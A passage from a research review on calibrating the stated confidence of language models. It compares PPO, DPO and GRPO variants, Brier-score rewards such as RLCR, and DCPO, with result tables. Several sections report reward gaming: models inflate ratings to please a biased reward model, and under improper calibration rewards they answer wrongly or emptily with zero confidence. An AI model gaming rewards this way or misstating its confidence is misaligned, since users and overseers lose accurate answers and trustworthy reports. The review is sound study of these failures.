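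The version of PPO that included ratings during training is better evidence for the mechanism. On an object-counting task, Llama's ECE and accuracy add up to exactly 1 and its AUROC is 0.5, as they would if the model rated every answer 10 out of 10. Once the reward model scored ratings as well, PPO could directly increase the reward by raising them. Mistral changed much less, perhaps because of its stronger penalty and lower learning rate.

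### Two repairs

PPO-M, for "calibrated reward modeling", changes the reward model before reinforcement learning starts. Leng and colleagues took roughly 2,500 pairs of responses from each of twelve open preference datasets. Where the datasets included quality scores, they kept only pairs whose scores differed clearly. Otherwise, when two solutions to a mathematics problem reach the same answer, the reward model might learn that the less elegant one deserves low confidence.

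They then made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each response and fine-tuned an existing reward model to minimise

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high)).

R is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. The loss falls when a high confidence rating raises the score of the preferred response and lowers the score of the other. PPO then runs as usual with the new reward model, and a quarter of the single-turn prompts ask for a rating. The method needs no answer key because it uses preference as a proxy for correctness.

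The correction was only partial. Llama's reward model preferred the high rating on worse responses 38% of the time, down from 94%. Its preference for the high rating on better responses also weakened, from 97% to 64%. Without ratings, it chose the better response about as often as before (82%, compared with 83%).

PPO-C, for "calibrated reward calculation", leaves the reward model alone and hides the rating from it:

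1. Remove the rating from the response and score what is left. Call this r̂.
2. Update a running average Δ of these scores, giving the latest batch a weight of 0.1 and the old average a weight of 0.9.
3. Rescale the rating to s, between 0 and 1, and give the model the reward r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5).

Suppose the running average score is 1. An answer that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 if the model rated its confidence 9, and 1.4 if it rated its confidence 2. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 at a confidence of 9 and 0.6 at a confidence of 2. High confidence therefore raises the reward for answers that score above average and lowers it for answers that score below average.

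The formula favours extreme ratings, a flaw the paper doesn't discuss. Because the reward is linear in s, the best rating is 10 when the answer's expected score is above average and 0 when it is below. A model that estimates a 70% chance of being right therefore never maximises its reward by writing 7. A rating of 0 also earns exactly Δ regardless of the answer's quality, so a model that gives this rating gains nothing by improving its answer. PPO-M has a milder version of the problem because its training data group 7 and 10 together as "high". A Brier-score reward would favour reporting the true probability, but it requires knowing which answers are right.

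### What the repairs changed

The table gives Llama-3-8B's ECE with step-by-step reasoning, with accuracy in brackets. "Professional knowledge" combines four MMLU subjects.

| Dataset | Before PPO | Standard PPO | PPO with rating prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.44 (55%) | 0.26 (74%) | 0.26 (74%) | 0.19 (77%) | 0.15 (76%) |
| SciQ | 0.09 (86%) | 0.09 (88%) | 0.13 (87%) | 0.04 (88%) | 0.02 (87%) |
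| CommonsenseQA | 0.19 (71%) | 0.18 (74%) | 0.27 (72%) | 0.16 (73%) | 0.12 (72%) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.44 (42%) | 0.47 (41%) | 0.55 (41%) | 0.43 (44%) | 0.33 (47%) |
| Object counting | 0.45 (54%) | 0.37 (63%) | 0.34 (66%) | 0.29 (70%) | 0.25 (70%) |
| Professional knowledge | 0.46 (42%) | 0.43 (46%) | 0.55 (43%) | 0.43 (44%) | 0.38 (44%) |

Across both models and both ways of prompting, PPO-M had a lower ECE than standard PPO in 23 of 24 comparisons, and PPO-C had a lower ECE in all 24. PPO-M and PPO with rating prompts differ only in the reward model, so the gap between their results is good evidence that the reward model's bias affects what the language model writes. The remaining errors are large. Nobody should trust the ratings of a model that is wrong on more than half of TruthfulQA and has an ECE of 0.33.

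Discrimination improved much less reliably than ECE. Leng and colleagues report consistently higher AUROC, but I count improvements over standard PPO in only 13 of 24 comparisons for PPO-M and 16 of 24 for PPO-C. On TruthfulQA without reasoning, PPO-C lowered Llama's ECE from 0.425 to 0.349, but AUROC also fell, from 0.54 to 0.49, slightly below chance. On the same dataset, the model trained with standard PPO tended to give ratings of 10, while the one trained with PPO-M tended to give 9. Some of the improvement in ECE seems to come from lowering all the ratings, which a developer could do afterwards without further training. An agent that uses such ratings to decide when to ask for help would ask more often, but not necessarily on the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

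Newer models can have the same weakness. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was correct or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a rating mostly indicated which model had produced it. This is a single unusual task, and the result may not hold for questions that provide more evidence.

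Neither repair did much harm to conversation. Leng and colleagues used MT-Bench, which has 80 multi-turn questions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical queries.

| Model and method | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, standard PPO | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, PPO-M | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, PPO-C | 7.87 | 13.7 |
| Mistral-7B, standard PPO | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| Mistral-7B, PPO-M | 7.95 | 9.9 |
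| Mistral-7B, PPO-C | 7.92 | 11.4 |

PPO-C involves some trade-off between calibration and response quality. When Leng and colleagues raised the multiplier in the formula from 0.5 to 2, Llama's ECE on CommonsenseQA without reasoning fell from 0.155 to 0.046, but its MT-Bench score also fell, from 8.03 to 7.87. Combining PPO-M and PPO-C generally did no better than using only one of them. Leng and colleagues attribute this to the retrained reward model having learned from responses with ratings attached, while PPO-C uses it to score responses without them.

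### Repairing a model after DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, so Leng and colleagues added the two PPO-M terms to the DPO loss. The resulting method, CDPO, trains a finished DPO model to make high ratings more likely after better responses and low ratings more likely after worse ones. As a control, they gave the same model ordinary DPO training on the same pairs without the ratings.

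For Mistral-7B on GSM8K with reasoning, the ECE was 0.42 after the original DPO, 0.35 after the control and 0.19 after CDPO. On CommonsenseQA the figures were 0.18, 0.09 and 0.07, so most of the improvement there came from the extra data. CDPO's clearest gains were in AUROC, where it beat the original DPO model in all 24 comparisons across Mistral and Llama. On GSM8K, it raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72. This may be because CDPO directly shows the language model which responses should carry which ratings, whereas with PPO the model has to learn this from a noisy reward. With CDPO, Mistral's Arena-Hard score rose from 13.4 to 15.9, but Llama's fell from 15.9 to 14.7.

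*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also repairs the model after preference tuning, because the finished model is often the only version available. It reports that further calibration-aware fine-tuning can correct the overconfidence left by DPO without compromising performance. The method targets the model's predicted probabilities, so the result doesn't show whether written confidence ratings would also improve.

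### Is pleasing the user to blame?

A popular explanation for these effects is that models learn to please people, who like confident agreement. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested a version of this by training Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers suggested in 3,000 trivia prompts. Under GRPO, agreeing scored +1, contradicting the user scored −1 and a neutral reply scored +0.2. Words such as "definitely" added up to 0.5.

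After the model had trained on the data twice, Sahoo measured its token-level confidence on 1,000 MMLU questions. Its ECE was 0.103, against 0.097 for the starting model. A difference of 0.006 or more would arise by chance 38% of the time (p = 0.38), so the experiment found no reliable effect. The abstract's phrase "consistent directional calibration degradation" overstates this result.

But this was also a weak test of the explanation. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo doesn't report how often it agreed afterwards, so we don't know whether it became sycophantic. If all four sampled answers to a prompt contradict the user, they all get the same −1, which gives GRPO no signal to make the model agree more. Sahoo also used LoRA, which may have protected calibration, as it did when Zhu and colleagues used it for instruction tuning.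 The MMLU questions also contained no user opinion for the model to agree with.

Sahoo estimates that detecting a rise of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The experiment can say more about large effects. The 95% intervals run from 0.075 to 0.126 for the starting model and from 0.082 to 0.135 for the trained one, so even their far ends are only 0.060 apart. A rise like GPT-4's 0.067 is therefore unlikely for this model and this amount of training. (The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so any damage from that stage is in the 0.097.)

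I think the two experiments together support only the claim that reward models can favour high confidence ratings and that PPO can turn that preference into inflated ratings. Whether rewarding agreement with users also distorts a model's token probabilities remains open. Overconfidence may arise even without a reward for pleasing users. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports that Xie and colleagues (2026) attribute it to reward optimisation more generally, including GRPO, which doesn't need human raters.

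## Adding a Brier score to a right-or-wrong reward

Outcome-based training needs no reward model that could favour a confident tone, but its right-or-wrong reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence. A model receives 1 for a correct answer whether it worked the answer out or guessed at random. If its chance of being correct is p, its expected reward is p whether it writes "10% sure" or "100% sure" under the answer.

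Under a right-or-wrong reward, a model gets nothing for admitting ignorance but may be rewarded for a guess. As a result, "the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure", says Mehul Damani, a doctoral student at MIT, in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*. The reward does not favour high stated confidence over low, but it also does nothing to correct an overconfident model.

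Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, supplied a reason by making stated confidence part of the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

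where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### Why honesty pays

At confidence q, a right answer receives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 2q − q², and a wrong answer receives −q². When q is 0.9, the rewards are 0.99 and −0.81. When q is 0.5, they are 0.75 and −0.25, and when q is 0, both are 0.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

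The term (q − p)² is zero when the model's reported confidence q equals its true chance of success p, and positive otherwise, so for any given answer the best report is q = p. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

Suppose a model can choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and another with a 30% chance. Reporting those chances earns an average reward of 0.36 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second. Claiming 90% confidence in the first answer lowers its average reward to 0.27.

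Here p is the chance that the model's answer is right, given the information available to the model about the question. Each answer is either right or wrong, so p is never observed directly in training. Over many similar questions, though, the reward pushes q towards the share that the model gets right.

RLCR also changes how much reward a model gains by improving. Under a right-or-wrong reward, raising the chance of success by ten percentage points always adds 0.10 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, a model whose stated confidence matches its chance of success gains only 0.02 by going from 5% to 15%, but 0.18 by going from 85% to 95%. The smaller gain at low success rates could slow learning on hard questions.

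### Calibration as the only reward

Without the correctness term, the expected reward is −(q − p)² − p(1 − p), where q is the model's reported confidence and p is its chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right that honestly reports 60% confidence earns −0.24 on average. If it instead writes nonsense and reports a confidence of 0, it earns 0, the highest reward available. A surely wrong answer therefore earns more than an honest attempt whenever the model is unsure.

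Damani and colleagues showed that this happens by taking a model already trained with right-or-wrong rewards and training it further with the Brier score as the only reward. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00.

A calibration-only reward can still work if it cannot change the answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel et al., 2025) rewards stated confidence with a logarithmic score, clipped to limit the penalty for extreme mistakes. According to Damani and colleagues, that work showed that applying the reward only to the text about confidence can preserve accuracy. They tried the same restriction with a Brier score and got 62.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. But the AUROC was only 0.53, compared with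 0.69 for RLCR, so the confidence ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

### What RLCR achieved on familiar questions

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. One training set contained 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. They trained a second model on 15,000 mathematics problems from Big-Math, all with numerical answers.

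For comparison, they trained the same base model with a right-or-wrong reward. This model never stated its confidence during training. At test time, they added a sentence after its answer that prompted it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also trained a classifier, a second model of the same size, to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

The table shows the results after training on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA test questions included both paragraphs needed to answer them, and the last three columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

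| Model and confidence measure | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
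| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. The 0.9-point difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error, although later work reports that RLCR can reduce accuracy.

In the same table, the right-or-wrong reward improved calibration on HotpotQA, lowering the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, although both the paper and MIT EECS claim that ordinary reinforcement learning damages calibration. Adding accuracy and ECE, as for the PPO models above, suggests that average confidence rose from about 93% to 100%, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them narrowed. On the other datasets, confidence rose by a similar amount but accuracy barely changed, so the gap widened. The model trained with this reward seems to have claimed near certainty everywhere, which would explain its AUROC of 0.50.

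For the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, token probabilities were more useful than stated confidence. They were just as overconfident, but they had the highest AUROC of any measure on HotpotQA, so a developer could correct much of the overconfidence by recalibrating them on held-out questions. Training had not removed all the information about which answers were likely to be wrong. Token probabilities aren't a general substitute for RLCR, though, because their AUROC was lower on the other datasets, and only 0.52 on mathematics problems after training on Big-Math.

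On those mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and kept accuracy at about 73%. The classifier also had an ECE of 0.10, and its AUROC was higher (0.78 against RLCR's 0.67). Training a second large model therefore worked at least as well on these problems, but it requires running two models for every answer.

Damani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, analyze the model's solutions to 500 problems. They matched the classifier's AUROC by first training the model to imitate these analyses. But this version's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. It often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A line in the prompt warning against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

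A test on the HotpotQA models suggests that RLCR's reward matters more than having the model write about its doubts. Asking the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, still far lower than the other model's.

The gains also depend on the starting model. Training OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with RLCR gave an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 for the right-or-wrong reward. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36.

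### Six datasets outside training

RLCR more than halved the average calibration error on unfamiliar datasets, but that average includes a large failure. The next table lists the ECE for each dataset after training on HotpotQA. SimpleQA contains questions about obscure facts, GPQA contains science questions written by experts, and MATH-500 contains harder math problems than GSM8K.

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | Base ECE | Right-or-wrong ECE | RLCR ECE |
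|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

On CommonsenseQA, RLCR made calibration much worse. Damani and colleagues point out that the other trained model did well there by coincidence, because it was nearly always certain and about 91% of its answers were right. That is a fair point about the comparison, but it doesn't explain RLCR's calibration error of 0.30. Since RLCR's accuracy was 91%, most of that error has to be underconfidence.

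If the calibration errors within each dataset all ran in the same direction, RLCR's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy differed by 79 points between the two datasets, but confidence differed by only about 15. The model seems to have learned confidence levels that suited HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, where it was right 44% of the time, and adjusted them too little for easier or harder questions. With an average confidence of 61%, an agent that acts only when its confidence is above 90% would defer on at least 30% of the CommonsenseQA questions, even though its answers were right 91% of the time.

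The ratings were more informative within a dataset. RLCR's AUROC was above 0.7 on four of the six datasets, including CommonsenseQA, and lowest on GPQA, at 0.55. A developer with some labelled questions from the new domain could therefore correct many of the ratings. Without such questions, it would be hard to know whether to raise or lower them.

Models trained with RLCR also gave inconsistent confidence scores to different answers to the same question. When a question has only one right answer, these scores should add up to at most 1. The sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than for models trained with a right-or-wrong reward alone.

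All of these tests use question answering. The model had to state its confidence as a number, but no action depended on it. The tests also graded each answer immediately, whereas an agent may take many steps before anyone knows whether the task has succeeded. The results therefore show that a Brier reward can make stated confidence more accurate, but not whether an agent trained this way would defer when its confidence is low.

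### Rewards that a model can game

RLCR subtracts the Brier score with a weight of exactly 1, the largest weight at which a model can't game the reward by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting low confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues worked out which combinations of rewards allow this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026).

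Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If the scoring is proper, a model with a chance p of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting p, which gives p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p). As p rises, this expected reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p). The change in reported confidence doesn't affect this rate, because honest reporting is already optimal. If f(p) is less than g(p), becoming more likely to answer correctly lowers the expected reward. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the developer only has to check that a right answer given with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer given with the same confidence.

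If the Brier score has a weight of k, a right answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − k more than a wrong one. With a weight of 2, this difference is negative, so the wrong answer earns more. The table shows an honest model's expected reward under four combinations and under the Brier score alone. The logarithmic reward adds ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence.

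| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong | Minus Brier (RLCR) | Minus 2 × Brier | Plus logarithmic score | Brier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Wherever the table shows a negative number, the model would earn more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With a doubled Brier score, this happens on every question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%.

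Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using Big-Math, DeepMath-103K (a set of difficult mathematics problems), and their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Reward | HotpotQA, both paragraphs | HotpotQA, one paragraph | HotpotQA, neither | DeepMath, easy | Big-Math, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 63% | 43% | 21% | 53% | 32% |
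| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% | 51% | 31% |
| Minus 2 × Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 32% |
| Plus logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% | 27% |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a doubled Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on HotpotQA questions with all their evidence and more than half on those with none, as we should expect if it gave up mainly where its chances were poor. By the end of training, it sometimes responded with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. It could have answered some of those questions correctly, even though these responses look like responsible abstention.

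An incentive to give up doesn't always lead a model to do so. On the hard Big-Math problems, the doubled Brier score did no harm, even though accuracy was well below 50%. Damani and colleagues also saw no gaming when they trained their 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with the logarithmic score, and its accuracy was 59.5%. They did see gaming in an artificial task, where the model predicted the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options and could decline by answering "−1". The model trained with the logarithmic reward declined almost every time, while the one trained with RLCR predicted correctly 34.4% of the time.

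Tan and colleagues do not establish what triggers the gaming. One possibility is that GRPO can reinforce giving up only if the model sometimes gives up when sampling answers, so the gaming may depend on the model, the prompt and the length of training. A developer who sees no gaming in a short run therefore can't assume there will be none in a longer run.

### Choosing a safer reward

The simplest precaution is to keep the Brier weight at 1 or below. A logarithmic score can also be safe if its weight is small and the model cannot report a confidence of exactly 0. Tan and colleagues set the lowest possible confidence to 1/202 and the weight to about 0.19, and accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained with the right-or-wrong reward alone.

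Developers should also compare the model's accuracy with that of a model trained on the right-or-wrong reward alone, separately for easy and hard questions. A model can learn to give wrong answers to hard questions with a confidence of 0 while improving on easy ones, and its overall accuracy may still rise. Calibration scores won't reveal the problem, because those wrong answers are perfectly calibrated.

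Among the rewards that a model can't game, the best choice depends on which mistakes in confidence matter most. We can think of each reward as a set of choices between acting and deferring, each with its own threshold t. Acting gains 1 − t if the answer is right and loses t if it is wrong, while deferring gains nothing. If the answer has probability p of being right, acting gains p − t on average, so it is better than deferring only when p is above t. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a model that reports confidence q acts whenever t is below q. Its average score across the thresholds is then q − q²/2 when it is right and −q²/2 when it is wrong. Doubling these scores gives the RLCR reward.

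RLCR therefore gives equal weight to every threshold, including many that a particular agent will never use. Tan and colleagues prove that other non-negative weights also produce rewards that a model can't game. One existing example, which they call the Brier-log hybrid, gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It gives a threshold of 0.9 five times as much weight as a threshold of 0.5. That could suit an agent that should act only above 0.9 because its mistakes are ten times as bad as asking for help.

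The hybrid reward also penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size, while RLCR treats them equally. In the experiments, asymmetric rewards like this generally shifted the models' confidence in the predicted direction. But on DeepMath's easy problems, the hybrid reduced accuracy to 33%, compared with 51% for RLCR. The proof shows only that a model gets the most reward by giving its best answer and reporting its confidence honestly. Training may still fail to find the best answers.

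## How confidence rises during outcome training, and a method that separates the two rewards

RLCR combines correctness and calibration in a single reward, and it barely reduced accuracy in its original HotpotQA test. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that such a reward forces a trade-off between the two goals, and they propose training a model's reasoning and its stated confidence separately.

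Their argument starts with ordinary outcome training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, with its long-reasoning mode off, on the mathematics problems in the DeepScaleR dataset. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and "positive calibration error" rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

### Which kind of confidence rose

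Positive calibration error (PCE) is ECE restricted to the groups of answers whose average confidence exceeds their accuracy. Under this definition, PCE cannot exceed ECE, because it includes only some of the terms in the same sum. Yet the trained model's reported PCE is 0.362, while its ECE is only 0.248. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over only the overconfident answers instead of all answers.

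The two PCE figures, which are for token-level confidence, also match the paper's averages over five mathematics benchmarks, not its AIME24 results, which are 0.431 and 0.505. For stated confidence, average PCE fell from 0.426 to 0.363, and ECE fell for both kinds of confidence, because accuracy improved by more than ten points.

The source of the rise to 0.98 is less clear. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and for the trained model on AIME24 that sum is 0.795 for token-level confidence and 0.915 for stated confidence. The curve that reaches 0.98 must therefore come from other questions or another calculation.

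Stated confidence may have had little room to rise. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), Ni, Bi and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset, and its average stated confidence on AIME24 was 0.972 before GRPO and 0.956 afterwards. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 43%, so it was extremely overconfident both times. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows clearer damage to calibration. GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on a set of hard science questions but also raised its ECE from 0.218 to 0.272.

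### Why probability might collapse onto one path

Ma and colleagues explain rising confidence with a theorem about paths, where a path is a complete response, including its reasoning. Accuracy on a question is the total probability of the correct paths. They claim that, without a term that rewards variety, maximising this total always puts all the probability on one correct path.

That claim is false as stated, even according to the paper's own appendix. If a question has two correct paths, a model gets perfect accuracy whether it gives each path a probability of 0.5 or gives one of them a probability of 1, so the reward doesn't favour either distribution.

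Collapse becomes likely if we add an assumption about how training gets to the optimum. Suppose each path has its own adjustable score, which the model converts into a probability as it does with logits, and training follows the gradient of accuracy in small steps. The score of path y then changes at the rate

π(y) × (R(y) − accuracy),

where π(y) is the path's probability and R(y) is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A correct path that is three times as likely as another therefore gains score three times as fast.

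If two correct paths start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong path starts at 0.6, the correct paths are at about 0.95 and 0.04 by the time accuracy reaches 99%. Sampling can widen this gap, since a rare correct path may not appear among the eight responses GRPO draws for a question.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one that limits sharpening in RLHF, would change the outcome because the optimal model under that penalty multiplies the starting probabilities of all correct paths by the same factor. With a penalty strength of 0.2, accuracy in the example also reaches 99%, but the two correct paths end at 0.74 and 0.25. Ma and colleagues set the penalty to zero, which is common in outcome training.

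After even a complete collapse, the model always gets the training question right, so its certainty on that question isn't overconfidence. To explain overconfidence, Ma and colleagues also need near certainty to spread to similar questions where the answer is wrong. This is plausible, but it is a claim about generalisation and doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem also concerns only the probability of a whole path, so it doesn't predict what number the model will write when asked how sure it is.

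### Do accuracy and calibration pull apart?

The claimed conflict is between training for accuracy and calibrating an overconfident model. Training for accuracy shifts probability towards correct paths, which usually have higher confidence than wrong ones, so average confidence rises. But an overconfident model needs lower confidence to be calibrated.

This reasoning leaves out the effect of higher accuracy on calibration. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.95 on correct paths and 0.85 on wrong ones, and 40% of its answers are correct. Its overall average confidence is 0.89, which is 0.49 too high. If accuracy rises to 50% and the averages for correct and wrong paths stay the same, overall confidence rises to 0.90 but is only 0.40 too high, so calibration improves.

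In the appendix, Ma and colleagues define the calibration loss as a function of confidence and accuracy, but they differentiate it only with respect to confidence, treating accuracy as fixed even though it depends on the same parameters. If we restore the missing term and measure miscalibration by the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, the conflict disappears. When accuracy rises by a small amount, average confidence rises by that amount times the difference in confidence between correct and wrong paths. This difference is at most 1, so the gap can't grow.

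The gradient argument doesn't prove that RLCR must lose accuracy, because RLCR compares each stated confidence with the outcome of the same answer and never rewards a correct answer less than a wrong one. The argument's fixed target makes sense for a reward that compares confidence with an accuracy measured beforehand. Such a reward could lower average confidence by making high-confidence paths less likely, which could reduce accuracy because those paths are more often correct.

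RLCR can still interfere with learning, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. A correct solution with low stated confidence therefore gets less credit for its reasoning than one with high stated confidence. When all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, a right-or-wrong reward gives no learning signal, but RLCR reinforces the responses that stated the lowest confidence, including their faulty reasoning.

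### Separate rewards for separate tokens

DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), the method that Ma and colleagues propose, splits each response in two. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker and a confidence between 0 and 1. Training then proceeds in four steps:

1. Score the reasoning and answer 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Set a target for the confidence, halfway between this score and the share of right answers in the group.
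3. Score the confidence by its distance from the target, with a minus sign.
4. Standardise the two sets of scores separately within the group, and apply each only to its own tokens.

The table below lists the advantages for an example group of four answers, two right and two wrong. The targets are 0.75 for the right answers and 0.25 for the wrong ones.

| Answer | Stated confidence | RLCR, all tokens | DCPO, reasoning and answer | DCPO, confidence |
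|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.9 | +1.23 | +1.00 | +0.94 |
| right | 0.3 | +0.51 | +1.00 | −0.47 |
| wrong | 0.1 | −0.27 | −1.00 | +0.94 |
| wrong | 0.9 | −1.47 | −1.00 | −1.41 |

DCPO gives both correct solutions full credit and penalises only the stated confidence of 0.3. The two rewards aren't completely separate, because both still update the same network.

Ma and colleagues include the group's accuracy in the target because a single outcome is a noisy estimate of how often the model succeeds on a question. In their tests, using only the answer's own outcome as the target lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 58.7%, and using only the group's accuracy raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.209.

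Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that the mixed target biases confidence towards the model's average success rate on the question. Suppose the model answers a question correctly half the time, but can identify one answer as 90% likely to be right. With groups of eight and a squared-error loss, it minimizes its expected loss by reporting 0.725 confidence in that answer instead of 0.9.

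DCPO uses absolute error, which causes a different problem because it isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model is right on 70% of its attempts at a question and can't tell which ones. In a large group, the target confidence is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Reporting 0.85 minimizes the expected absolute error, because that is the target 70% of the time. At a 30% success rate, the best report is 0.15. Ma and colleagues' proof that DCPO yields calibrated confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't apply to the reward they used.

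### The disputed cost in accuracy

DCPO nevertheless lowered the ECE of stated confidence across the five mathematics benchmarks, from 0.435 for the starting model to 0.128. RLCR achieved most of the same improvement, reaching 0.139. DCPO's larger advantage over RLCR was in accuracy, at 60.8% against 56.5%.

The GRPO model scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state its confidence, and 57.4% with the confidence prompt, which it had never seen in training. RLCR is therefore 3.9 points less accurate than GRPO without the prompt, and 0.9 points less accurate than GRPO with it. The 3.9-point gap better reflects what the model could have learned, because RLCR trained with the prompt and could adapt to it.

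Other details of the comparison also put RLCR at a disadvantage. In the one confidence prompt that Ma and colleagues print, the model must give a number straight after its answer, without the written analysis of doubts used in the original method. Some of the test sets are also small. On AIME24, RLCR's accuracy was 32.8%, against 40.0% for GRPO with the same prompt, a difference of about nine answers out of 120.

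A better test of the separation itself is Ma and colleagues' ablation, which removed it from DCPO. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE doubled to 0.258.

Two later papers reran RLCR and DCPO on Qwen3-8B. The researchers were promoting their own methods, so they had no reason to favour either of these. The table shows accuracy, with the ECE of stated confidence in brackets.

| Experiment | GRPO, answer only | GRPO, with confidence | RLCR | DCPO |
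|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 60.4% | 57.4% (0.372) | 56.5% (0.139) | 60.8% (0.128) |
| Ni and colleagues, mathematics | 63.8% | 60.2% (0.339) | 53.9% (0.105) | 58.8% (0.139) |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | not reported | 70.6% (0.199) | 68.2% (0.159) | 72.2% (0.217) |
| Fan and colleagues, code | not reported | 58.1% (0.182) | 55.3% (0.075) | 57.6% (0.153) |

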